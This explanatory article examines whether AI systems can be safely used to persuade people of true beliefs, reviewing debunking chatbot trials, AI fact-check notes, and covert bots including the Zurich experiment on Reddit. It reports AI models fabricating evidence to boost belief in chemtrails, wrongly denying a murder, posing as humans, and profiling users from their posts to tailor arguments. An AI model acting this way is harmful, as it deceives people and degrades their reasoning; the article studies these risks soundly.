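# Whether AI Persuasion Can Be Safely Used to Promote True Beliefs

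## What a truth-promoting AI persuader is

A truth-promoting AI persuader is an AI system deployed to persuade people of what its deployer believes is true. Most current examples run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Researchers have used such systems to counter conspiracy theories, diet myths and misleading social media posts. The definition doesn't require the deployer to be right, and much of the dispute over these systems stems from the possibility that the deployer is wrong.

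A person might half believe that the white trails behind aircraft come from a secret spraying programme. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Information on Contrails from Aircraft* explains that the trails form when water vapour condenses on engine soot and freezes in the cold air. They vanish within minutes in dry air, but in humid air they can last for more than a day and spread into thin cloud. Believers in "chemtrails" think instead that the planes release chemicals to control minds, populations or the weather. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 Americans about a secret programme of this kind, in which 38.9% were unsure, 10.3% thought it somewhat true and 9.9% thought it completely true. *RFK Jr.’s ‘chemtrails’ probe shows the power conspiracy theories have* (Armour, 2025) describes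 a government probe into the idea.

### Four systems that might meet this person

An AI persuader might wait for someone to ask it a question. On the social network X, users write "@grok is this true?" under a post, and the platform's chatbot, Grok, usually answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of such requests, cites a count of 1,555,275 in English to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The post's author and everyone else in the thread also receive the answer, though they didn't ask for it, and some users tag the bot only to mock the author.

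Or the person might seek out an argument by using DebunkBot, a chatbot for people willing to have a conspiracy belief challenged. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, users describe the belief in their own words, rate how strongly they hold it, and get back a calm list of points against it, which they can dispute. In the experiment behind DebunkBot, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" participants and gave it each participant's written reasons and starting rating.

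A labelled public bot comments without being asked. For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender*, Logé and Ghori (2025) ran a YouTube account whose profile described it as an AI that fact-checks videos and sparks debate. It posted comments under videos about dieting and about the "manosphere", a network of sites hostile to feminism. YouTube removed many of the early comments, probably because they contained links or were labelled as coming from a bot. Logé and Ghori then dropped the links and spaced the comments out. More comments got through, but without links they were harder for readers to check.

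X runs a similar but more restrained system. Its Community Notes feature lets users attach short corrections to posts, and since 2025 it has also accepted notes written by AI systems. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) deployed one such AI writer for three months and published 1,614 notes. Each note carried an AI label and addressed a post that users had already flagged. X shows a note to the public only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

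The last system is a covert bot, an account that poses as another member of the public and argues about contrails without revealing that a machine writes its replies. Such a bot is simple to set up. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) ran the same automated procedure on Reddit from a self-declared bot account and from accounts that claimed to be human, one of which introduced its owner as "a longtime fan and lurker". These accounts gave out awards and did not argue with anyone, but their targets had not consented, and the paper acknowledges "a mild form of deception".

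All four systems could send the half-believer the same sentence about ice crystals. They differ in who starts the exchange, what the person knows about the speaker, and whether the system is designed to argue for a particular conclusion. A good argument for DebunkBot therefore gives only weak support for the covert bot, and a debate about "deploying persuasion" will go badly if it treats the four systems as one.

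### Persuading, manipulating and informing

Persuasion in the broad sense is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Some writers use the word only for fair means. *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft philosophy paper by McKenna, defines persuasion to exclude coercion, force and manipulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use the broad sense and distinguish two kinds. As King (2026) summarizes them in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, rational persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. King's example is two AI models that give health advice, one supplying facts for an informed decision and the other using fear to force a bad one.

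That wording suits health scares, but it misses a kind of case that matters for truth-promoting AI. Suppose a bot invents a study of aircraft exhaust, and the half-believer gives up the spraying theory because of it. This case fits neither half of the definition, because the method is deceptive but the resulting belief is true.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, gives a better definition. It counts an AI output as manipulative when the output is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition applies whether or not the final belief is true. The paper accordingly separates process harm, which lies in the manner of the influence,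 from outcome harm, which lies in what the person goes on to believe or do. The invented exhaust study does process harm even if the outcome is excellent. Honest argument can also do outcome harm. For example, sound reasons for a healthier diet may lead someone into an eating disorder.

Informing is giving people information without trying to bring them to a particular conclusion. It differs from persuasion in its aim rather than its effects, since a plain answer about humidity may change a mind that a long speech would not. McKenna borrows a definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, under which one party rationally persuades another only by giving reasons. The other must adopt the new attitude because of some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. A chatbot may have no intentions, so McKenna looks to the people who run it. For DebunkBot, their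 written instruction settles whether it aims to persuade. A general assistant is harder to classify because its maker has also shaped what it tends to answer, often with several aims at once.

In practice these categories are hard to separate, most often because no reply can include everything and so each must emphasize some facts over others. A bot could truthfully tell the half-believer that contrails are ice and that the federal government knows of none formed on purpose over the United States to alter the weather. It could leave out two other facts on the EPA page: low-flying planes do spray pesticides and fire retardant, and long-lasting contrails may slightly warm the climate. Every sentence would be true, but the listener could still come away with a false picture. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways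 AI can manipulate, but they grant that any conversation has to arrange its information somehow.

Flattery raises a different problem, because praise and politeness build trust, which makes people more open to bad arguments as well as good ones. Rand acknowledged to Nieman Lab that the debunking AI "does a lot of rapport building". Logé and Ghori scored their bot's comments partly on whether they mirrored the tone of the video and its audience. Read strictly, Mitchell and Douglas's "only by giving reasons" criterion would disqualify both systems, but it would also disqualify most good schoolteachers, which suggests that the strict reading asks too much. Warmth seems harmless if it keeps someone listening to the evidence, but it becomes a problem when it replaces the evidence.

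Volume is the hardest case, because every claim may be a real reason. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the AI made an average of 35 claims per conversation. About a dozen were concrete, checkable and relevant to the participant's belief. Few people can check a dozen claims during a conversation, so a high claim density (the number of checkable claims per conversation, true or not) persuades partly through quantity. McKenna worries that volume could have a similar effect across society, because the few organisations able to run such systems could crowd public debate with their own arguments, even if the arguments are decent.

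El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", but some cases are still clear. Fabricating evidence and pretending to be human are manipulation, even if people can disagree about compliments.

### How experiments measure persuasion

In most experiments, participants rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, talk with the AI, and rate it again. A comparison group does something else between the two ratings, so that researchers can subtract the change that would have happened anyway and report the remainder as the effect, in percentage points.

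In an invented trial, eight people who half believe in chemtrails rate their belief before and after talking with a chatbot. Four of them talk with a debunking bot. Their ratings start at 40, 50, 60 and 70, an average of 55, and end at 37, 50, 20 and 65, an average of 43. The other four talk with the same model about gardening, and their average falls from 55 to 53. The first group fell by 12 points and the comparison group by 2, so the bot's effect is a 10-point reduction. This is an average change in belief and does not mean that one person in ten changed their mind. One participant accounted for most of the first group's drop, and another's rating did not change.

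The measured effect of an AI persuader depends on what it is compared with. In the original DebunkBot experiment, the comparison group talked with an AI about an unrelated topic, so the effect includes everything the debunking conversation did. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group read static information cards that also favoured one side. This design measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so the same bot would probably show a smaller effect. Costello and colleagues used no comparison group and measured the same people before and after, because earlier trials had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated.

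None of these numbers measures accuracy by itself. A falling rating is an improvement only if the claim is false, and someone has to check that separately. Costello and colleagues ran their participants' chosen theories through an automated fact-check, which classed 91% as false and 2% as true.

### What "safe" could mean

One lenient test of safety is whether people's beliefs become more accurate on average. Suppose a persuader moves people 10 points towards whatever its operator believes, equally well for true and false claims, and the operator is right about nine claims in ten. If each claim reaches an audience of the same size, the average movement towards the truth is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10), or 8 points. An operator who is right about six claims in ten still passes, with a gain of 2 points. Any operator who is right more than half the time would pass, even though the audience for each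 mistaken claim would end up 10 points further from the truth.

A further test of an AI persuader is whether the damage stays limited when it is wrong or someone misuses it. One participant in the trials by Costello and colleagues was 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. The researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o, with its standard safeguards in place, to argue for the theory. It supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10%. The case is extreme, but it shows that the same capability can be used for harm as readily as for good.

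The recovery also depended on the researchers knowing whom they had misled and still being in contact with that person, which is seldom the case in a public deployment. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, which took place on Reddit, describes messaging people afterwards to explain as unviable. Operators can instead set limits before a message appears, as Community Notes does by having raters assess notes first. In Li and Bakker's trial, only about 13% of the AI notes were shown publicly, partly because they arrived later than human notes and received fewer ratings.

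A persuader could pass both of these tests and still treat people badly, so it must also respect the people it addresses. They should know what is speaking to them, be free to decline, and hear reasons they can weigh. The covert bot fails this test because it hides what it is, and El-Sayed and colleagues put deception and lack of transparency in their highest category of risk. DebunkBot does well, since its users choose to have the argument. The labelled public bot is honest about its nature but still practises a mild epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people form beliefs, without consulting them, to make those beliefs more accurate. Respect also has practical importance in the chemtrails case. Buck and colleagues warn that treating the belief solely as misinformation to correct will probably make people feel manipulated, when manipulation by elites is what they feared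 in the first place.

Openness may weaken an AI persuader less than its operators expect. Rand told Nieman Lab that in a follow-up study, unpublished at the time, researchers warned participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief, and the AI "still worked just as well". However, those people had agreed to join a study. Logé and Ghori, who used an openly labeled AI in the comments under YouTube videos, thought it highly likely that the label put some users off. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

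People who weigh these tests differently reach three positions. Some would deploy truth-promoting persuaders, at least against harmful falsehoods where the evidence is firm. Others would not build AI that tries to change minds, however good the cause. A third group would build AI that informs people. It would lay out the evidence on contrails, for example, and let the half-believer draw the conclusion.

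## The case for using AI to argue people out of false beliefs

People who favour AI persuaders begin with the harm that false beliefs do. Their usual example is the conspiracy theory, which explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. According to Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people susceptible to such theories are more likely to defy pandemic restrictions and refuse vaccines. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a study of a bot that asks questions instead of arguing, also links this susceptibility to crime and political violence. These are associations, so talking someone out of a theory may not change how they behave.

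Supporters also argue that people can't correct false beliefs on anything like the scale needed. A committed believer often knows far more about the theory than the relative or teacher who tries to rebut it, and believers differ in their reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues examined the claims that 112 Americans made in support of the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians with other groups. Of those claims, 60% were made by no other participant, so a leaflet answering the popular arguments would have left most of them unanswered. A language model can respond to whatever a particular person brings up. Thomas Costello, who led the DebunkBot research, told Carnegie Mellon University that AI may also have an advantage in heated exchanges "because the AI model is tireless".

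The case for deployment depends heavily on one set of experiments from 2024, because most researchers had long thought that argument didn't work on such people.

### The DebunkBot experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that many people who believe conspiracy theories have never heard a good answer to their own reasons. Psychologists have often explained these beliefs instead by the needs they satisfy, such as a need for certainty or control. On that view, evidence should change few minds because believers want to believe. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports how the three researchers tested their idea on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

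OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's account of a theory into one sentence, and the researchers kept only people who rated that sentence at least 50 out of 100. About 60% of them then argued with the AI for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The others talked with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

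In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the comparison group. In a repeat with a differently worded opening question, the difference was 12.3 points. These results are usually summarized as a 20% fall, which is relative to where people started, so a person at 80 would typically drop to about 64. Most people did not end up as disbelievers. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group.

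The change lasted, with no significant rebound when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The conversation also somewhat reduced belief in theories it didn't cover. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after the debunking conversation and rose by 1.6 points in the comparison group. Two months later, the debunked group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Participants also said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. Their intentions to join a protest supporting it did not change significantly, but few had planned to protest to begin with.

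An AI that made things up could produce the same results, so the team hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of the AI's claims, taken from example conversations on 11 kinds of theory. The checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This is a good record, but it covers only one model on much-discussed subjects, and checking claims one at a time is a poor way to detect true statements used to mislead. In 1.2% of cases, participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The AI was told to argue against these beliefs too, but they did not weaken. This is only a hint that the method spares true beliefs, because the group was very small.

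Costello said that the effect was four to five times what he and his colleagues had expected, and that they rechecked the data. Bago and Bonnefon (2024), in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, compared it with earlier interventions that encouraged analytical thinking, which had lowered conspiracy belief by only one to six points. This comparison somewhat favors the AI, because much of the earlier work had a different goal, such as building resistance to conspiracy theories in general, or tested arguments on randomly chosen people, who had less belief to lose.

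### Harder targets

Participants in the DebunkBot experiments could choose any theory, and many chose old ones. The most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Ballot and colleagues remark that it probably has little bearing on most people's lives today. Later trials addressed beliefs that people might have more reason to defend.

Before the 2024 election, while the subject was still a live political issue, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 US presidential election. An AI fact-checked each participant's own claim, and in one version it also tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both versions lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest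 deniers, which is encouraging, though they also had the most room to fall because they started near the top of the scale.

The antisemitism trial by Rabb and colleagues, which the Anti-Defamation League published, tested AI debunking on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. Its 1,224 participants each endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Belief was 13.1 points lower after a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after a conversation about working from home. A third group only learned that researchers had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief was 9.3 points lower after the debunking conversation than after this message, so most of the conversation's effect came from something other than disapproval.

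Attitudes towards Jews did not improve significantly across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the comparison group. The effect on belief faded more than in the original experiments. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the immediate effect remained about a month later. The debunked group kept roughly 80% of its drop (belief fell from 82 to 67, then rose to 70), but belief in the comparison group had meanwhile drifted down without any debunking.

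New conspiracy theories pose a different problem, because nobody has yet assembled the evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among 472 and 1,042 believers respectively, conversations with Google's Gemini models lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than a chat about cats and dogs, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a sheet of 15 sourced facts about the event. These effects are about half the size of those for older theories, but the AI had little information to draw on so soon after the events.

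The Kirk experiment also produced the most troubling error in this line of research. In 34 of roughly a thousand conversations about the killing, the AI wrongly denied that anyone had murdered him. Excluding those conversations barely changes the measured effect. The error is still a problem for anyone who wants to deploy such a system, because the model is most likely to be wrong about breaking news, where a fast correction would be most useful.

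The spillover results from these two shootings are mixed. When police found a second gunman on Trump's property two months later, people who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, the debunking conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

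Supporters most want the method to work in health, but its effects there are smaller. Ballot and colleagues invited people to debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a bot. When participants knew that it was an AI, their confidence in the theory dropped by 7 points, and 12% of them crossed the midpoint into scepticism, compared with under 1% of the comparison group. That is about one extra sceptic for every nine participants. The drop was nearly twice as large when the researchers passed the bot off as human, which matters for the argument over disclosure. The street-epistemologist study cites work by Altay and colleagues in which a chatbot increased intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. It also cites work by the same group in which a chatbot defending genetically modified food did no better than a written list of the same arguments.

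Bago and Bonnefon reasoned that climate scepticism already responds to counterevidence, so it might respond even better to the fuller, more flexible counterevidence that an AI can supply. But they warned that the technique may work better on beliefs that people have thought about at length than on shallow ones with few reasons behind them.

Some evidence supports that warning. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue with 506 people about a conspiracy theory and with 449 others about a different belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by only 5 for the rest. If the pattern holds, the main result from DebunkBot overstates how much an AI could reduce belief in ordinary misinformation, much of which people believe casually.

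### What does the work

DebunkBot's conversations contain courtesy, attention and praise as well as facts, and any of these might be responsible for the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested this in *Just the facts* by varying the conversation in eight ways across 1,297 participants. In some versions they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, or asked them to treat the exchange as a debate. In others the AI kept its answers short, or offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect persisted in every version except one, in which the AI had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

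Other trials removed or altered the social aspects of the conversation. Boissin and colleagues found that it made no difference to instruct the AI to sound more like a person or to tell participants they were talking to an expert. In the election experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, arguments tailored to a person's values did no better than arguments tailored only to their claim. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand said that unpublished experiments on rapport found a neutral bot worked as well as an affirming one, while a condescending bot was somewhat less effective when people knew it was an AI. Courtesy may therefore keep people engaged without itself persuading them.

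Results from the one bot in these studies that used no facts support the same conclusion. The street-epistemologist bot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had, but gave them no evidence. Their belief weakened slightly, about as much as it did in people who reflected on the same questions without a bot. Reflection had a similar effect on mundane beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism. A method that lowers confidence in true and false beliefs alike is a poor way to promote truth, however respectful it is, whereas presenting evidence may at least help people tell the two apart.

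The way facts reach a person also makes a difference. People who read 15 facts about the Trump or Kirk shooting changed their minds much less than those who talked with the AI. The conversation was both interactive and tailored to each participant's reasons, and the comparison with a fact sheet can't separate the effects of the two. In the Trump case, there were also few facts to use. The AI relied less on evidence and reasoning than it had with older theories, and more often urged caution while little was known, asked open questions or recommended credible sources. It still lowered belief by 7 points. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that new beliefs may not be firmly held yet, and that believers also have little evidence at that stage.

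In *Just the facts*, the AI that supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade also reduced false beliefs. The evidence that debunking works is therefore partly evidence for using AI that only informs people.

### Good news about human reason?

Some writers think the trials vindicate people as well as machines. In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay from December 2025, the psychologist Tom Stafford discusses two large studies of AI and political opinion. In one, researchers told models to use various techniques from psychology, including appeals to moral values and to what other people think, but plain argument from facts and evidence worked best. Stafford concludes that language models have no secret "Words of Power" and change minds the way anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. If that is how they work, he sees no reason to fear them more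 than books, which have also been full of lies for centuries.

Stafford also argues that facts constrain every persuader, and that people can check a model's output against what they learn from friends, newspapers, fact-checkers and their own eyes. He expects a model that keeps pushing falsehoods to lose the trust its influence depends on, so whoever has the better case should have the advantage in the long run. Bago and Bonnefon are more guarded. They take DebunkBot as showing that compelling evidence can counter even deeply entrenched views, and they think a way of correcting such views on a large scale "may be within reach".

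The trials support part of this argument. They are hard to reconcile with the old view that evidence can't change conspiracy believers' minds, and they suggest that earlier debunkers often failed because their evidence was too general. But people can respond to evidence without being able to recognize good evidence. When Costello and colleagues had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories, those arguments also persuaded people, unless the researchers required the model to make accurate claims. Stafford would reply that liars eventually get found out, but that is a prediction about years of public use, which experiments lasting a few minutes can't confirm.

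### What the transcripts show

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make the most detailed criticism of this research in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, drawing on their own analysis of the participant transcripts that the DebunkBot team had published. They accept that randomized trials can detect an effect, but they object that the trials define persuasion as a short-term change on a survey scale and so miss how people actually deal with a machine that is arguing with them.

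Many participants argued back, especially those most invested in their theory. Some judged the bot naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows", and another thought that it took anything in writing as the truth. This apparent gullibility gave them a reason to dismiss whatever the bot said, although researchers usually assume that people trust a machine more when they see human qualities in it. Other participants believed that liberals program all chatbots. A few were simply furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

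Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may leave some people worse off. These participants appear in a survey as unpersuaded, but the argument may have hardened their belief or taught them to distrust AI in general. The critics acknowledge that researchers still dispute how often corrections backfire. They want follow-up interviews, better debriefing for people who resist, and an independent board to advise on which topics researchers should try to persuade people about.

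They also question what the trials tested. DebunkBot produced about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and the text was different for every participant. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method built on open questions and affirmation, without being instructed to. A trial can show that the conversations work as a whole without identifying what they contain, and a new model or a small change to the instructions might change that content.

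The two-month follow-up is strong evidence against the objection that changes in belief were measured only in the short term, and the one-month result for antisemitic theories is weaker evidence. Participants probably weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, either. In the antisemitism trial, people who learned that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had just as clear a hint about the desired answer, but they changed their beliefs far less. There is no comparable evidence for behaviour, because the DebunkBot team measured only what people said they intended to do.

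The most committed believers are harder to persuade, as Wardle and colleagues say, but talking to a chatbot still weakened their beliefs on average. Belief fell by 5.8 points among DebunkBot participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and by 9.1 among those who endorsed almost every conspiracy theory they were asked about. A statistical search across many kinds of participant found no group in which belief was likely to rise. Belief also fell among people with very little trust in AI, though by less than among those who trusted it. The antisemitism trial likewise found a smaller effect in the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

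But a drop in average belief doesn't rule out that some people became more convinced. If nine out of ten committed believers each drop by 8 points and the tenth rises by 10, the average still falls by 6.2 points, which looks like a success for the whole group. A more direct test would compare the share of people whose belief rose after debunking with the share whose belief rose after an unrelated chat. In the street-epistemologist study, there were signs that belief might have strengthened among the most conspiratorial participants, but its bot supplied no evidence, so the result may not apply to DebunkBot.

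People who left early are another reason to take the critics seriously. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the cats-and-dogs group and none of those who read the fact sheet. The debunking group was larger, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted everyone who quit as unchanged. That is cautious if those people were just bored, but it overstates the bot's effect if they left angry and more convinced than before. When the researchers recalculated the results under a worst-case assumption about who had left, the bot's advantage over an unrelated chat mostly held up, but its advantage over the fact sheet became uncertain. In the larger Kirk experiment, all the significant results survived the same check.

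Some experimental evidence also supports the worry about wider distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people who came to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less in general. Someone who already thinks that liberals program every chatbot could easily take a debunking conversation as proof of that belief.

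### Who would choose to use one

All of these trials recruited people for surveys, usually for pay, and the argument came as part of the task. A public bot has to attract people who hold the belief and are willing to hear arguments against it. The DebunkBot team thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to have their beliefs challenged. Bago and Bonnefon see the same obstacle, since believers tend to distrust scientific institutions and have little reason to visit a website scientists built to change their minds.

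Even paid participants sometimes leave before an experiment ends. Only 1.8% dropped out of the first DebunkBot experiment, which used attentive survey-takers. Boissin and colleagues recruited through Lucid, a supplier whose participants mostly answer commercial surveys and are less attentive, and about 43% left early when the speaker was an AI. Ordinary internet users, who aren't paid, would probably be even less patient.

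Supporters have suggested several ways to reach people who hold false beliefs. A search engine could answer a query about a conspiracy theory with an AI summary and invite a reply, but Bago and Bonnefon point out that a short generic summary lacks the length and specific answers that made the dialogues effective. Automated accounts could reply to people who post false claims, though users might find them intrusive and block them. Bago and Bonnefon see more promise in friends and relatives, who could either persuade a believer to talk to the bot or use its facts and calm tone in their own conversations. Rabb and colleagues also suggest advertising and recommendations from people whom believers trust. They warn that believers may think the bot is part of the conspiracy, and suggest that openness about its goals and instructions might help.

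DebunkBot has a public website, which had drawn more than 100,000 visitors by 2025 without paid promotion, according to Pioneers of AI's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* Teachers have told Costello that they use it in class to teach critical thinking, and he recommends it for finding one's own blind spots or settling an argument with someone else. These are good uses, but they suggest an audience of students, curious people and sceptics who are arguing with a relative. The visitor count doesn't show how many people arrived believing a conspiracy theory, or how many left less confident in it.

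Getting more believers to use a bot may matter more than making it more persuasive. If a bot lowers belief by 12 points in everyone who uses it, but only one believer in fifty uses it, average belief among all believers falls by about a quarter of a point. Doubling the bot's effect would lower the average by about another quarter of a point, and so would persuading one more believer in fifty to use it.

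## The case against AI that sets out to change minds

People who oppose building AI persuaders can accept most of what the debunking trials found, including that the conversations weaken false beliefs and that facts account for most of the effect. They object that a persuader starts every conversation with its conclusion already chosen. Many also worry about people who never agreed to the conversation, and about what developers teach a model when they reward it for winning agreement.

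### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

When two people argue, either may change their mind, but a debunking bot's instructions fix its conclusion before the conversation starts. Nothing DebunkBot participants wrote could have counted as a reason for the bot to change sides, even when they named a real conspiracy such as MK Ultra.

Critics complain that a persuader treats its listener as a target. Here, the model's instructions include the participant's reasons so that the model can find the reply most likely to persuade that participant. In a discussion between equals, those reasons would also help determine who is right.

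Human persuaders often behave in the same way. A doctor who explains that smoking causes cancer doesn't expect the patient to prove otherwise during the appointment, and few patients feel insulted. But the doctor's view came from evidence and would change if the evidence did. The operator of a bot can meet the same standard by reading the conversations and correcting the bot when users are right, though this takes work. In the conversations where the AI denied that anyone had murdered Charlie Kirk, any participant who objected was right, but only someone outside the conversation could have corrected the AI.

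Another form of the objection is that it is irrational to let an AI's arguments change your mind. McKenna concludes that it isn't, because someone who hears good arguments and adjusts their beliefs is responding to evidence, whoever supplied it. The harder cases involve facts that listeners can't check, so they have to judge the source instead. McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes. This defence works better for chatbots in general than for chatbots designed to persuade, which may select facts to support one side.

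McKenna is less sure about an argument drawn from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that a person who knows only their own side of a case "knows little of that". Beliefs that people repeat but can no longer defend become what Mill called dead dogmas. Someone might give up the chemtrail theory because a bot out-argued them, and then be unable to explain to a friend why contrails form. If most people came to hold their beliefs this way, a society could lose the habit of working things out. McKenna can imagine this future but can't see what would lead to it, since the technology doesn't force people to stop arguing among themselves. By Mill's standard, the bot in the debunking trials may even have helped, since it gave participants the case against their theory and many had probably heard only the case for it.

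McKenna also compares AI persuaders to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who were reputed to argue any side for a fee. A person who argues sincerely is committed to what they say, whereas a language model will defend or condemn meat-eating on request. But people often lie because they have a stake in the outcome, so lacking one is not obviously a fault. The comparison does show that an AI persuader does not endorse an argument just by making it. Listeners who want to know whether anyone endorses it have to look to the operator, so they need to know who the operator is.

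### Is an opt-in debunker paternalistic?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 article, and one of his main examples was the courtroom. Judges keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may give it too much weight. The jurors know less, but their verdicts may be more accurate. Goldman thought this kind of control is sometimes justified.

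Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice at greater length in a 2013 book. He argued that people are too confident in their own judgment, so they tend to turn down help with their thinking even when they need it. If so, leaving everyone to improve their own beliefs will often fail. But he placed the burden of proof on the person interfering, who needs good evidence that doing so will improve the beliefs of the people affected.

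DebunkBot's public website is not paternalistic on this account, because it doesn't interfere with its users' inquiry. They ask for the argument as part of that inquiry and can close the page at any time.

The philosopher George Tsai takes a stricter view. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), he argued that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic, when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to weigh the evidence and steps in before they have had a chance to do so. This objection also largely fails to apply to an invited debunker, but it would apply to a general assistant that lectured someone on contrails when they had asked only about flight times.

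Many real cases fall between these two. A relative might press a believer to try the bot, or a teacher might set it as classwork, which a pupil can't easily refuse. Participants in the trials had agreed only to take part in a study, which is weaker consent than wanting to have a particular belief challenged. A labelled bot that comments under videos doesn't ask its readers first, but it takes nothing away from them, so it interferes less than a judge who withholds evidence.

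One weakness of the opt-in model is that the people most confident in a false belief are the least likely to ask for a rebuttal, as Ahlstrom-Vij's argument would predict. Operators who want to reach them will be tempted to drop the opt-in requirement, even though it makes the system respectful. They would then have to meet the burden of proof, and the trials don't clearly let them do that, since belief can fall on average even if some people came out worse.

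Comparing a bot to a courtroom also makes the bot seem subject to more checks than it is. Courts have public rules of evidence, a lawyer for each side, and a higher court that can review the judge's decisions. A bot that picks its targets on social media has none of these checks unless its operator builds them. And anyone who distrusts the audience's judgment because people are overconfident has equal reason to distrust the judgment of whoever decides to correct them.

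### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of covert AI persuasion took place between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its members did not know that some of the replies came from machines. These were bigger issues than paternalism, because the posters had asked for persuasion.

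*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary by unnamed researchers linked to the University of Zurich, describes their method. Their software selected new posts that didn't depend on recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply. The first drew only on the post itself. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

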